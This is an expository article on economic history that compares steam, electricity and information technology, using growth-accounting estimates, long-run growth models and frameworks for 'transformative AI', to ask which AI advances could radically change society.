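# What past general-purpose technologies can teach about which AI advances could radically transform society

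## What makes a technology transformative, and what makes it radically so?

A general-purpose technology is one that has many uses, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the sectors that adopt it. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the usual examples. Economists and historians study these technologies because they seem to account for much of the growth in living standards since the eighteenth century, and many now ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) is also a general-purpose technology.

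General-purpose technologies differ in how much they change society. Electricity changed factories, homes and communication, and a modern country could hardly function without it, but historians do not usually rank its arrival with the larger changes of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. In the agricultural revolution, hunter-gatherers became farmers in large settled societies. The industrial revolution began in Britain in the mid-eighteenth century and started the sustained economic growth that continues today. How much AI can be expected to change society depends partly on what set these two revolutions apart from all other technological changes, and on whether anyone could have predicted the difference.

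### What counts as a general-purpose technology

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general-purpose technology" to economics in a 1995 paper. They attributed three traits to such technologies, which Nuvolari sets out in *Understanding successive industrial revolutions*. The technology performs a general function, so many sectors can use it. Engineers can keep improving its efficiency for a long time. And it generates "innovation complementarities", meaning that its adoption leads to further technical progress in the sectors that use it. The electric motor shows the third trait. In a steam-powered factory, a single central shaft drove all the machines, and those that needed the most power had to stand close to it. Once each machine had its own motor, managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work.

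Ten years later, in their book *Economic Transformations*, Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar gave a similar definition. They defined a general-purpose technology as a single generic technology, recognisable as the same thing throughout its life, that starts with much room for improvement and comes to be widely used, with many uses and many spillover effects (consequences for other technologies and other people). They found about two dozen in history, including the domestication of plants, writing, bronze, the printing press, railways and the Internet. They also included some ways of organising work, such as the factory system and mass production.

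### Two measures of productivity

Economists usually judge a technology's effect on an economy by looking at productivity, which they measure in two ways. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. Total factor productivity is the part of output that measured capital and labour do not explain.

Suppose that ten people in a bakery bake 1,000 loaves a day, or 100 each. The owner adds ovens, so that the bakery has 30 percent more equipment, and also rearranges the shifts. The same ten people now bake 1,150 loaves. Labour productivity has gone up by 15 percent. To find out how much of this came from the ovens, economists use growth accounting, a method that divides growth among its sources by the following rule:

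growth of output = (capital's share of income × growth of capital) + (labour's share of income × growth of labour) + growth of total factor productivity

If a third of the bakery's income goes to the owners of its equipment, the ovens account for a third of 30 percent, or 10 percent. Labour did not grow, so it accounts for nothing. The remaining 5 percent is growth in total factor productivity, probably caused by the new shifts.

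Whole economies can show the same pattern. In the History News Network interview *Alexander J. Field*, the Santa Clara University economist says that the United States produced almost 40 percent more in 1941 than in 1929, with virtually no increase in private capital or hours of labour. Nearly all of that growth therefore came from higher total factor productivity, which Field attributes to advances in technology and organisation.

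Total factor productivity is a remainder, though, so it captures whatever the other terms miss, including measurement errors. It can also stay flat while technology changes quickly. Computing advanced a great deal in the late 1980s, but measured productivity growth hardly changed.

### Whether the category is any use

Field is also a leading critic of the idea of general-purpose technologies, which he questioned in a 2008 paper and again in a chapter of his 2011 book, *A Great Leap Forward*. He argues that generality is a poor guide to importance. The cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seed, had one purpose but arguably large effects on productivity, while the felt-tipped pen has many uses and hardly any effect. Field also doubts that the histories of steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to support general lessons.

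Other historians have complained about the length of the lists. Paul David and Gavin Wright wrote in 1999 that the concept might be "getting out of hand", since history may not have been long enough to hold so many separate revolutions. Mokyr (2006), in a review of *Economic Transformations*, could not see why ships should qualify when screws do not, given that almost any mechanical device needs screws. (The book's answer is that ships can carry nearly anything, and so complement nearly every other technique.)

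A more serious complaint is that some definitions include the technology's effects. The economists Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau wrote in 2005 that a general-purpose technology is a method important enough to have "a protracted aggregate impact", meaning a long-lasting effect on the economy as a whole. If a technology qualifies only once it has had a large effect, then general-purpose technologies have large effects by definition. The definition in *Economic Transformations* has a milder version of this problem, because nobody can check whether a technology "eventually comes to be widely used" until that has happened.

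Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, who wrote that book, have since replied. Their 2018 review, *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, defines a general-purpose technology by six technical characteristics and leaves out growth and productivity. Such a technology develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies. It makes many later inventions possible, some of which typically transform economic, political or social life. It has no close substitutes, has many applications, and starts out crude and evolves.

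Bekar and colleagues' best example is the laser. It meets all six of their conditions for a general-purpose technology, and astronomers, shops and hospitals all use it, but it caused none of the economic disruption that came with most of the others. They think this is because lasers fitted into the existing economy, whereas steam and computers required substantial changes to it. An economist whose definition required large effects would have to exclude lasers, and so couldn't ask why they differed from electricity.

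The felt-tipped pen fails the theory's fourth condition because many other tools can be used for writing. The theory also allows that technologies that aren't general-purpose, such as the cotton gin, can be important. A category can be useful even if its boundary is blurred. Economists usefully distinguish monopoly from competition, for example, even though an industry can have any number of firms from one upwards.

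This answers the charge of circularity fairly well, but the resulting category does not help a forecaster much. The third characteristic still depends on how society turned out. The sixth means that a technology does not become general-purpose at a clear moment. The electronic computer was plainly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and plainly was one by 1990, but people can argue about any year in between. Bekar and colleagues also hold that research can show that a technology belongs in the category but can seldom show that it does not, because further study might find the missing characteristics. Even a promising technology may not become general-purpose. Hydrogen fuel cells had many of the right features, but at the time of the review nobody had made them efficient enough for general use.

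Being a general-purpose technology doesn't determine the size of a technology's effect either. Carlaw and Lipsey built a mathematical model of an economy in which new general-purpose technologies arrive from time to time, and ran it many times. They found no consistent link between the arrival of any one technology and a rise or fall in growth. Several arriving together could shift the growth rate, as could an unusually powerful one, but more often the effects of technologies at different stages cancelled out. The technologies did keep growth going, since it slowed and eventually stopped when the modellers allowed no new ones to arrive.

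So even if AI is a general-purpose technology, that does not settle how much it will change society, and not everyone agrees that it is one. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) called the label premature and possibly wrong. Their argument that it was premature predates the present generation of AI systems. They also argued that the concept was meant for an individual technology, while AI is closer to a growing infrastructure made up of many technologies.

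### Three levels of change

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as potential future AI that causes "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". The phrase caught on, and its meaning broadened. Consultancies and governments were already writing that AI was "transforming" banking or American life, meaning something far smaller. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) therefore refined Karnofsky's definition by separating three levels of change.

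All three rest on practically irreversible change. A change is practically irreversible if no group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources that people have at the time. Trying to do without electricity today would very likely kill many people, because hospitals and trade depend on it. Nuclear weapons are irreversible for a different reason. States know how to build them, and that knowledge has permanently changed how great powers weigh a war. However, irreversibility alone does not make a technology transformative. The QWERTY keyboard has been nearly impossible to replace since the nineteenth century, but it did not remake society.

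Two further properties, breadth and extremity, determine how transformative a technology is. Breadth is the number of areas of life that a change affects. Extremity is the size of the change relative to its period. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone assess extremity using measures of human progress such as income, physical health, and the energy that people capture and use.

| Level | What changes | Historical analogue |
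|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain | Nuclear weapons, in warfare |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible change across most important aspects of life and society, usually with a general rise in productivity | Electricity; the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | Change as broad as at the level above, and extreme enough to shift the measures of human progress or to reverse trends that had seemed permanent | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

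The clause about reversing trends gives a second way to reach the top level. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's example is the inequality between nations that colonialism left behind, which many people have thought practically permanent. Sufficiently advanced AI might erase it or make it worse.

The scale is rougher than it looks in the table. For convenience, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone treat breadth and extremity as rising together, which leaves no obvious place for an enormous change confined to one field. They also define each level by an AI technology's *potential* effects, since nobody can be sure of the actual ones beforehand. Placing a new technology on the scale therefore means forecasting its effects, whereas we can place electricity because we have seen what it did. They make such a forecast when they link the radical level to AI that could perform most economically relevant tasks.

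### Why steam and not electricity?

The table's right-hand column lists technologies as analogues for the lower two levels but two periods of history for the top one. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledge this mismatch. They find no agreement that any single technology has ever brought about radical change by itself, and they think clusters of technologies, perhaps together with other social conditions, were responsible.

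The case for treating steam as an exception is weak, though it is the obvious candidate. By Mokyr's account, even *Economic Transformations*, where one might expect more emphasis on steam, treats it as a fairly minor factor in the Industrial Revolution. Its measured contribution to growth was small at first because, as the IMF (2025) observes, the sectors that used steam were a small part of the economy. Steam use also stayed concentrated in a few industries. Nuvolari's figures for British industry show that mining, textiles and metal manufacture had 82 percent of the steam engines in 1800 and still had 71 percent of the steam horsepower in 1907. Nuvolari prefers to credit a "development block" of activities that stimulated one another, namely machinery, machine tools, steam engines, coal and ironmaking.

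Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone are not quite consistent here. Elsewhere in the same paper, they write that one critical technology seems to have driven each revolution at the outset, plant domestication in the first and steam power in the second. The two statements are compatible only if steam power started a change that other technologies and conditions then carried much further. That account would fit AI reasonably well, since they describe AI as an underlying method that yields a cluster of technologies, including language processing, computer vision and robot learning.

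Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone make a more important concession by leaving open why steam accompanied a change in the course of human history while electricity did not accompany one on this scale. Both are general-purpose technologies by every definition given above, both took decades to develop, and both ended up in factories and transport.

Whether history can help identify which AI advances would be radically transformative depends on what made earlier technologies so. If steam had some property that electricity lacked, researchers could look for that property in AI. If the difference lay in what surrounded steam (the coal, the machinery, and the state of knowledge in eighteenth-century Britain), they would need to examine the economy and the science into which AI arrives, not just AI systems.

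The contrast may also be partly an effect of how people draw the comparison. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "industrial revolution" both for the arrival of steam and coal and for the whole shift to modern economic growth that followed. Electricity came in the middle of that growth and helped to sustain it. The broader usage therefore compares electricity with an era that includes electricity's own contributions, and no single technology could come out ahead in such a comparison.

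## Which changes in history count as radical, judged by long-run data?

A change belongs at the top level of the scale if it shifts the measures of human progress. One way to find such changes is to plot those measures over thousands of years and look for where the trends change. Several researchers have done this with estimates of health, income, energy use and total output. They agree that an extraordinary change occurred in the nineteenth century but disagree about nearly everything before it.

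### Six measures of well-being and power

In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (2017), Muehlhauser looked for aspects of human well-being that scholars had estimated as far back as 1000 BCE. He excluded happiness and the quality of social life because nobody measured them until recently, which left six measures.

Muehlhauser used life expectancy at birth to represent physical health. Historians put the world average before industrialisation between 25 and 30 years, and he drew this as a slowly rising line. He used two measures of income. The first is gross domestic product (GDP) per person, the value of what an economy produces divided by its population. He took these figures from estimates by the economist Brad DeLong. The second is the share of people in extreme poverty, living on less than a dollar a day. Estimates of that share begin in 1820, so he drew another gentle slope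 for the earlier centuries, when nearly everyone was very poor.

The other three measure people's power to live as they want. The historian Ian Morris has estimated energy capture, the kilocalories per person per day that a society obtains as food, fuel and raw materials. Morris has also scored societies' capacity to make war, which Muehlhauser uses as a proxy for technology in general because a country that can fly bombs across the world within hours can also fly people and goods. Both of Morris's series cover only the leading regions of East and West at each date. The last measure is the share of people who live in a democracy. The data start in 1800, when the share was 0.69 percent, and Muehlhauser set all earlier years to zero.

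All six curves stay nearly flat until about 1800 and then turn sharply, most of them between 1800 and 1880. On DeLong's figures, GDP per person stayed between about $90 and $200 (in 1990 prices) from ancient times to 1800, then reached $300 by 1850, $679 by 1900 and $6,539 by 2000. Life expectancy may have varied by about 5 years over the pre-industrial period, and by 2000 it was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak. For comparison, a universal cure for cancer would add less than 3 years to life expectancy in the United States.

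Muehlhauser found no other event in recorded history, good or bad, that had a comparable effect. The Black Death killed nearly 10 percent of the world's population, yet life expectancy soon returned to roughly its old level. Even the Second World War is only a small kink in the curve of world population.

Some of the flatness is assumed, because Muehlhauser drew parts of three of the six curves where no estimates exist. DeLong also had to infer incomes before 1820 from population growth. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, compared DeLong's results with later estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison. Maddison's figures show average income falling slightly between the years 1 and 1000 and then rising by a quarter by 1500, while DeLong's method gives a substantial rise in the first thousand years and very little after that.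 Errors of this size could not produce a thirtyfold rise, so the turn after 1800 is not in doubt, though the small movements before it are mostly guesswork.

The six measures are also not fully independent evidence, because people in rich societies tend to live longer, use more energy and have stronger armies. The shared timing of the changes doesn't establish their cause either. Muehlhauser assumes for convenience that the industrial revolution caused these changes, but calls this "quite plausibly wrong".

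### A series of growth modes

Muehlhauser's charts begin thousands of years after farming did, so they cannot show whether the agricultural revolution was an equally large break. To study that question, researchers use a cruder measure, the total output of the world economy. When most people lived near subsistence, output rose and fell with population, so researchers can roughly estimate output from guesses about population.

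In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Hanson (1998) used 54 such estimates, going back to 2 million BCE, to describe history as a series of growth modes. A growth mode is a long period in which the world economy grows at a roughly steady rate, and so doubles in a roughly constant time, until a faster mode takes over. Hanson's preferred model, from a May 2000 revision, has three modes.

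| Growth mode | Time for world output to double | Date the mode takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting (all foraging) | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE |

Each mode grows more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson's explanation is that parts of an economy often grow faster than the whole, but almost always slow down once the size of the total economy limits them. Very rarely, a fast-growing part remakes the economy around it, and total growth speeds up to match.

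The model also estimates how abruptly each mode took over. Farming displaced hunting fairly abruptly, which makes sense if the two competed for land and labour. Industry took over much more gradually. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology improved farming.

This gradual takeover explains the odd date in the table's last row. Hanson defines the takeover as the point when industry's contribution exceeds that of the older economy. Until then, total output grows more slowly than industry's 6.3-year doubling time would suggest. Even allowing for this, the model's figures imply that world output should have doubled in about 13 years at the start of this century. By Roodman's figures, it took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

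Hanson also tried a simpler model that adds four exponential curves together. It fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent against 1.7. It has two industrial modes instead of one. The first doubles every 58 years and becomes dominant in 1730, and the second doubles every 15 years and becomes dominant in 1903. Hanson suspects that the 58-year curve has no historical meaning and only smooths the join between its neighbours, so matching the two dates to steam and electricity may be a mistake. The same 54 data points can yield one modern break or two, depending on how the modeller joins the curves.

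### One long acceleration

The rival view is that there were no separate modes and growth has been speeding up all along. The economist Michael Kremer gave it its classic form in 1993. A larger population contains more people who might invent something. Inventions raise output, and in a poor society higher output feeds more people, who then invent more. The growth rate therefore rises as the economy gets larger, a pattern known as hyperbolic growth. The simplest equation for it is:

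dy/dt = a·y^(1+B)

In the equation dy/dt = a·y^(1+B), y is the size of the economy, dy/dt is how much it grows per year, a is a constant, and B is the strength of the feedback. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, a·y^B. If B is zero, the growth rate never changes, and growth is exponential. If B is 1, an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. If B is 0.5, its growth rate is about 1.4 times as high.

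Solving the equation shows that an economy of size y takes (1 − 2^(−B)) / (a·B·y^B) years to double. Each doubling of y multiplies the bottom of this fraction by 2^B, so the next doubling is shorter by that factor. It takes half as long as the last one if B is 1, and about 71 percent as long if B is 0.5. Suppose that the first doubling takes 1,000 years:

| Doubling | B = 0 | B = 0.5 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
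| First | 1,000 years | 1,000 years | 1,000 years |
| Second | 1,000 years | 707 years | 500 years |
| Third | 1,000 years | 500 years | 250 years |
| Fifth | 1,000 years | 250 years | 63 years |
| Tenth | 1,000 years | 44 years | 2 years |
| All doublings added together | No limit | 3,414 years | 2,000 years |

In the last row, if B is above zero, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period, and output becomes infinite on a definite date. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues pointed this out for world population in 1960 and, apparently in jest, gave the date as Friday 13 November 2026. World population growth instead peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

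Estimates of B differ. Kremer's regressions on population gave 1.03 and 1.22. For world output between the years 1 and 1973, *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) uses a curve that corresponds to a B of 0.5. Roodman's preferred estimate, for world output since 10,000 BCE, is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

Roodman's version of the equation includes random shocks, because a plague or a lucky invention affects all the growth that follows. As a result, simulated histories vary widely. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) shows a set of twenty in which one economy takes off by 3000 BCE and others still have not by 5000 CE. Actual world output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths, which is a good fit for a model with four parameters.

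The model's misses are more informative, though. When Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths. In similar tests, output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, while output since 1990 was low in the simulated range. So the nineteenth century looks like a break with the past even in a model that allows for accelerating growth.

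### How much the early data can support

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) found "very little empirical support" for hyperbolic growth before the twentieth century. Garfinkel mainly objects to the data. Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE seem to come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book, and later figures are also unreliable. A commenter on Garfinkel's post, who otherwise favours continuous acceleration, agreed that the apparent acceleration after year 1 could vanish if the population estimate for that year were wrong by a factor of 1.5.

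The answer also depends on the estimation method. Garfinkel found that Kremer's model may not produce hyperbolic growth when one of its key parameters is estimated from newer data. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* describes growth rates in DeLong's series as rising roughly in line with the size of the economy, which would make B about 1, but Roodman's technique gives 0.52 for DeLong's output series since 10,000 BCE. When Garfinkel fitted a similar equation to population data that stop at 1700, the plausible range for B was about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero.

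Garfinkel's alternative is a one-time phase change, in which growth was slow and perhaps irregular under farming, and the growth rate then rose once, in the centuries around the industrial revolution. Garfinkel considers this at least as consistent with the evidence as a long hyperbolic trend.

Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1. In a comment on the post, also collected in *All of David Roodman's Comments + Replies*, Roodman objected that the important question is whether B is above zero, since any positive value means that growth accelerates and eventually heads for infinity. An estimate of 0.55, eleven standard errors above zero, easily meets that standard. Garfinkel accepted the criticism.

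However, that estimate uses data up to 2019, and everyone agrees that growth sped up after 1700. An equation that allows only steady acceleration will also give a positive B when fitted to a sudden jump. The dispute is about the earlier centuries, and there Garfinkel's range is too wide to distinguish steady growth from a B of nearly 0.5. Roodman checked the effect of bad data by moving all the uncertain figures up or down together, and B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. But that check does not cover a mistake in a single period, such as in the population estimate for the year 1. In the same reply, Roodman allowed that growth may be best seen as accelerating in episodes.

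Continuous acceleration is the simpler model because it needs fewer parameters than a series of growth modes. The same commenter noted that three separate exponentials fit the data after 1500 very badly. Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, calls the record a reasonable though ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, which seems about right. The figures before 1500 are too poor to distinguish smooth acceleration from a few jumps, but they are good enough to show how unusual the last two centuries have been.

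### Farming brought more people, not richer ones

Whether the agricultural revolution counts as radical depends on the measure. In Hanson's preferred model, farming made world output nearly 200 times as large as it would have been with hunting alone, and it raised the growth rate by a larger factor than industry did. In terms of total output, farming was at least as big a break as industrialisation.

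Nearly all of that output went to feeding more people. In Roodman's data, average income is $400 a year in 10,000 BCE and $566 in 1500, a rise of about 40 percent in more than eleven thousand years. Even this small rise is doubtful, because the $400 is Maddison's figure for bare subsistence, which Roodman assigned to everyone who lived in or before 10,000 BCE. If foragers lived better than early farmers, the series could not show it. Roodman notes that living standards may even have declined through most of history, as improvements in growing wheat or raising sheep went to supporting larger populations. Health may have declined too, but Muehlhauser's life expectancy series starts far too late to show that.

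Muehlhauser calls the agricultural revolution perhaps the best rival to the industrial one, but sets it aside for lack of data. If the data existed, they might show that the average person's life did not improve, or got worse. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone put both revolutions at the top of the three-level scale, but they judge extremity by measures such as income and physical health, and farming may fail on both. It clearly qualifies if judged by population, the speed of growth, or the kinds of society that became possible later. The measures could also give conflicting results for a future technology, for example one that multiplied output while most people became no better off.

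The choice of measure also affects how well the models fit. When Roodman applied the hyperbolic equation to income per person, the estimate of B rose to 1.7 and the median simulated economy exploded by 6600 BCE. Income per person was flat for too long, and then rose too suddenly, for one smooth equation to describe it.

### Forecasting from two or three cases

Two accelerations are enough to show that the growth rate of the world economy can change enormously. Expecting it to stay near its present level for centuries means relying on a fairly short stretch of history. But we can't estimate the probability of a transition from these two cases, because nobody knows how many chances for one there were. Continents might have served as separate trials, but Roodman found the early records of Africa and the Americas too thin for that, and Eurasia dominates the world total anyway.

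People who study growth may also be a biased sample of observers. When Roodman extended the data back to 1 million BCE, the fitted model implied a 97.8 percent chance that growth would never take off. Roodman doubts that the model holds over so long a period. If it did, only people in the rare histories where growth took off would exist to study it, so they would always find transitions in their past.

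Forecasts of timing have not held up well. Hanson assumed that the next transition would come once the industrial mode had grown by as much as an earlier mode had. The two earlier modes of world output give dates of 1976 and 1996, which have passed, or 2067 and 2075, depending on how growth is counted. When Hanson refitted the preferred model to data that ended in 1900, the doubling time for industry hardly changed, at 6.4 years, but the date of its takeover moved from 2020 to about 2060. Roodman's equation gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output. If growth keeps falling short of the equation, as it has since 1960, later estimates will give a later date.

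The size of the next jump in growth is harder to predict than it looks. Growth sped up by factors of roughly 250 and 140 in the two past transitions, so Hanson's preferred model gives the next mode a doubling time of about two weeks. But one of the three ratios behind that forecast compares the growth of the hunting economy with the evolution of larger animal brains, so it isn't a ratio of economic growth rates. The four-curve model, which fits nearly as well, gives doubling times from under three weeks to four years.

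Under the hyperbolic equation, growth keeps rising until something outside the equation stops it, with no shift to a new mode. When Roodman added a stock of natural resources that production uses up, the simulated explosion ended with output collapsing to zero. According to AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?*, if growth instead comes in a series of modes, it may be slower than under continuous acceleration while the present mode lasts, and a much faster mode may follow.

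None of these forecasts identifies a technology that would start the next transition. Output is the only variable in Roodman's equation, so a new crop and a steam engine enter it only through their effects on output. Hanson looked for the cause of the industrial mode by searching for activities that were already growing at the new speed before the whole economy was. One candidate is scientific journals, whose number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took around a century to double. Hanson considers this only weak evidence that organised science drove industrial growth.

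The same search could turn up early signs of another growth mode, and in 2000 Hanson pointed to computer hardware, which had been doubling every year or two for decades. But according to Hanson, activities that grow faster than the economy nearly always slow down before they change its overall growth rate.

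## How much did steam, electricity and computers each add to growth?

Data on total output show when growth sped up, but not which technologies were responsible. Economic historians can estimate one technology's contribution with growth accounting, by separating its equipment and its improvements from the rest of the economy. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) does this for steam in Britain and compares the results with computers in the United States. By its estimates, steam added almost nothing to growth in the first decades of the Industrial Revolution, and even in its best years it added less than computers did in the 1970s and 1980s.

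### Isolating one technology

The basic growth-accounting equation explains the growth of output. To explain labour productivity instead, economists subtract the growth of labour from both sides. Since the income shares of capital and labour add up to one, this leaves:

growth of labour productivity = (capital's share of income × growth of capital per worker) + growth of total factor productivity

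A new technology can work through both terms. Workers may get more of the new equipment, which economists call capital deepening. The firms that make the equipment, or use it to sell a service such as transport, may also become more efficient, which raises total factor productivity. To isolate steam, Crafts splits each term in two:

growth of labour productivity = (steam capital's share of income × growth of steam capital per worker) + (other capital's share of income × growth of other capital per worker) + (steam sector's output as a share of GDP × growth of its total factor productivity) + (other sectors' output as a share of GDP × growth of their total factor productivity)

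Steam's contribution is the sum of the two steam terms. Between 1850 and 1870, British railways' profits were 2.1 percent of national income, and railway capital per worker grew by 5.9 percent a year. Multiplying the two gives 0.12 percentage points of growth a year. Railway output was 4 percent of GDP, and the railways' total factor productivity grew by 3.5 percent a year, which gives another 0.14 points. Together, that makes 0.26 points a year from railways. Stationary steam engines, which drove pumps and factory machines, contributed 0.12 more, for a total of 0.38.

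The same arithmetic explains why a new technology contributes little at first, however fast it spreads. Between 1760 and 1800, steam horsepower per worker grew by 4.3 percent a year. But income from steam engines was only 0.1 percent of national income, so the increase in steam power added just 0.004 percentage points a year to growth.

Income shares are the right weights only if firms pay for each input exactly what it adds to output. If an extra £100 of capital adds £130 of output, the method gives capital too little weight. Most research on steam and railways made this assumption without testing it.

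### The estimates compared

The table compares Crafts's figures for steam (stationary engines and railways) with his figures for American information technology (computers, software and telecommunications equipment), which he derived from work by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel. The electricity estimate comes from an earlier Crafts paper, *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001), named after Robert Solow's 1987 remark that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. All figures are percentage points of growth a year.

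| Technology | Period | From capital deepening | From its own total factor productivity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–30 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–50 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–70 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.56, including 0.20 from spillovers |
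| Information technology, United States | 1974–90 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–95 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.02 | 0.77 | 1.79 |

Steam's contribution peaked about a century after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. The 2004 journal version of Crafts's steam paper also counts steamships, which raises steam's contribution in the last two periods to 0.41 and 0.31 percentage points a year but leaves the earlier figures unchanged. Information technology was already contributing 0.68 percentage points a year in the period when Robert Solow remarked that computers were not showing up in the productivity statistics. Crafts suggests that the real paradox is why economists had expected so much from it.

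The electricity figure is the least certain. Crafts chose generous assumptions for the older technologies so that any bias would favor them over computers. For example, he weighted electrical equipment by its share of the capital stock in 1925, although it was much scarcer in 1899. The figure also measures electricity's contribution to total output rather than to output per worker, but this makes little difference because electrical capital earned only about 3 percent of income.

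Twenty years later, *Growth accounting in economic history* (Crafts and Woltjer, 2021) gave much lower figures for electricity: 0.10 percentage points a year for 1899–1919, 0.14 for 1919–29 (or 0.37 with spillovers), and 0.20 for 1929–41. The average for 1899–1929 is about 0.19 at most, a third of the earlier estimate and well below steam's peak. These estimates therefore don't settle whether steam or electricity added more per year, but computers added at least as much as either.

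A technology could also make up for a small yearly contribution by lasting longer. In 2003 Crafts thought it was too early to say whether computers would have a larger total effect than steam. On Crafts and Woltjer's figures, their total effect was already larger by 2012. Steam's yearly contributions add up to about 25 percentage points over the 150 years from 1760 to 1910, and information technology's add up to about 35 points over the 38 years from 1974 to 2012.

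All growth was slower in the nineteenth century, though, so steam looks weaker than it was for its time. Crafts also calculated each technology's share of the growth in GDP per person. Steam's share was only 2.4 percent in 1800–30 but 24 percent in 1830–60, once there were railways. That is close to electricity's 28 percent for 1899–1929 and information technology's 30 percent for 1974–90. Steam hardly mattered by any of these measures before 1830, but after that it mattered about as much to its own economy as the later technologies did to theirs.

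### Working out a social saving

Crafts estimated total factor productivity in steam power from its social saving, which is how much more it would have cost society to get the same service from the older technology. Here the older technology is the steam engine of 1870, and the newer one is the steam engine of 1910.

In a Lancashire textile mill, one horsepower of steam cost £8.0 a year in 1870, counting coal, labour, interest and wear, and £4.0 in 1910. In constant prices of 1900, these costs were £7.9 and £4.0. Crafts multiplied the difference by the 9.659 million horsepower in use near the end of the period:

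£7.9 − £4.0 = £3.9 saved per horsepower per year

£3.9 × 9.659 million = £37.67 million per year, or 1.84 percent of GDP

1.84 percent ÷ 40 years = about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year

The price of steam power had halved, which means total factor productivity in supplying it grew by 1.7 percent a year. But this added only 0.05 percentage points a year to growth in the whole economy, because power was a small share of total spending.

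The calculation assumes that firms would have used as much steam power in 1910 even if it had still cost what it did in 1870. But they would have used less and found other ways to manage, so they would have lost less than £37.67 million. This is why economists long treated a social saving as an upper limit on what a technology was worth.

Robert Fogel, whose 1964 book on American railroads made the concept of social saving famous, believed that only the social saving should count. Without railroads, he argued, investors would have earned a normal return on something else, so capital deepening is not a gain from the technology. Crafts points out that Fogel's measure is equivalent to the total factor productivity part of growth accounting. Counting only that part lowers steam's best figure from 0.38 to 0.20 and information technology's figure for 1974–90 from 0.68 to 0.27. This narrows the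 gap, but steam's figure is still lower.

Other historians who used the method also found small effects. Nick von Tunzelmann estimated in 1978 that without Watt's engine, British national income in 1800 would have been about 0.1 percent lower.

### The dispute over American railroads

Fogel estimated that the United States would have lost 2.7 percent of its output in 1890 if it had relied on waterways and wagons instead of railroads. From this he concluded that "no single innovation was vital for economic growth in the nineteenth century".

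Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, returned to the question by measuring each county's market access, or how cheaply it could trade with other counties. A new line changes market access even in places it does not touch, so comparing counties with and without tracks would miss part of its effect. They estimated that removing the railroads would have cut the value of American farmland by 60 percent, and that more canals and better country roads could have made up little of the loss. The lost land value is equivalent to 3.2 percent of national output a year, only slightly more than Fogel's estimate of 2.7 percent.

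Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, reached a much larger estimate by dropping the assumption that the price firms pay for each input equals the value it adds to output. They digitised census records of manufacturing by county and industry for 1860, 1870 and 1880. On average, a county's manufacturers spent about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of revenue. Hornbeck and Rotemberg take this as a sign that firms were using too few inputs, perhaps because they could not borrow enough or because they charged high markups. An extra dollar spent on inputs would then have produced more than a dollar's worth of goods.

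Under these conditions, a railroad brings gains beyond cheaper transport because it gives a county's manufacturers more customers and cheaper supplies. They expand, and each expansion yields more than it costs. Hornbeck and Rotemberg define a county's productivity as the value of what it produces minus the cost of producing it. Between 1860 and 1880, productivity grew 20 percent more in counties whose market access rose by one standard deviation more than in others. Most of the extra growth came from using more inputs, not from using them more efficiently.

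They then modelled the American economy of 1890 without railroads. With the same total population, national productivity would have been 5.5 percent lower. Fogel's 2.7 percent covered only the cost of transport, so the two losses add up to about three times his estimate. If enough people had instead stayed out of the country to keep the rest as well off as they were with railroads, the population would have been 66 percent smaller and productivity 26.7 percent lower. The canals Fogel proposed would have offset only 12 percent of that loss.

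The larger figure is for a smaller country whose workers are assumed to be no worse off, and most of the missing people would have lived somewhere else. Hornbeck and Rotemberg think the actual change in population would have been between the two extremes. If the population had been a third smaller, which roughly corresponds to removing immigrants and their children, the productivity loss would have been 14 percent. The case with a fixed population is more useful for judging living standards. In that case, workers' real wages fall by a third, because the same number of people crowd into the places that ships can reach and pay more for goods.

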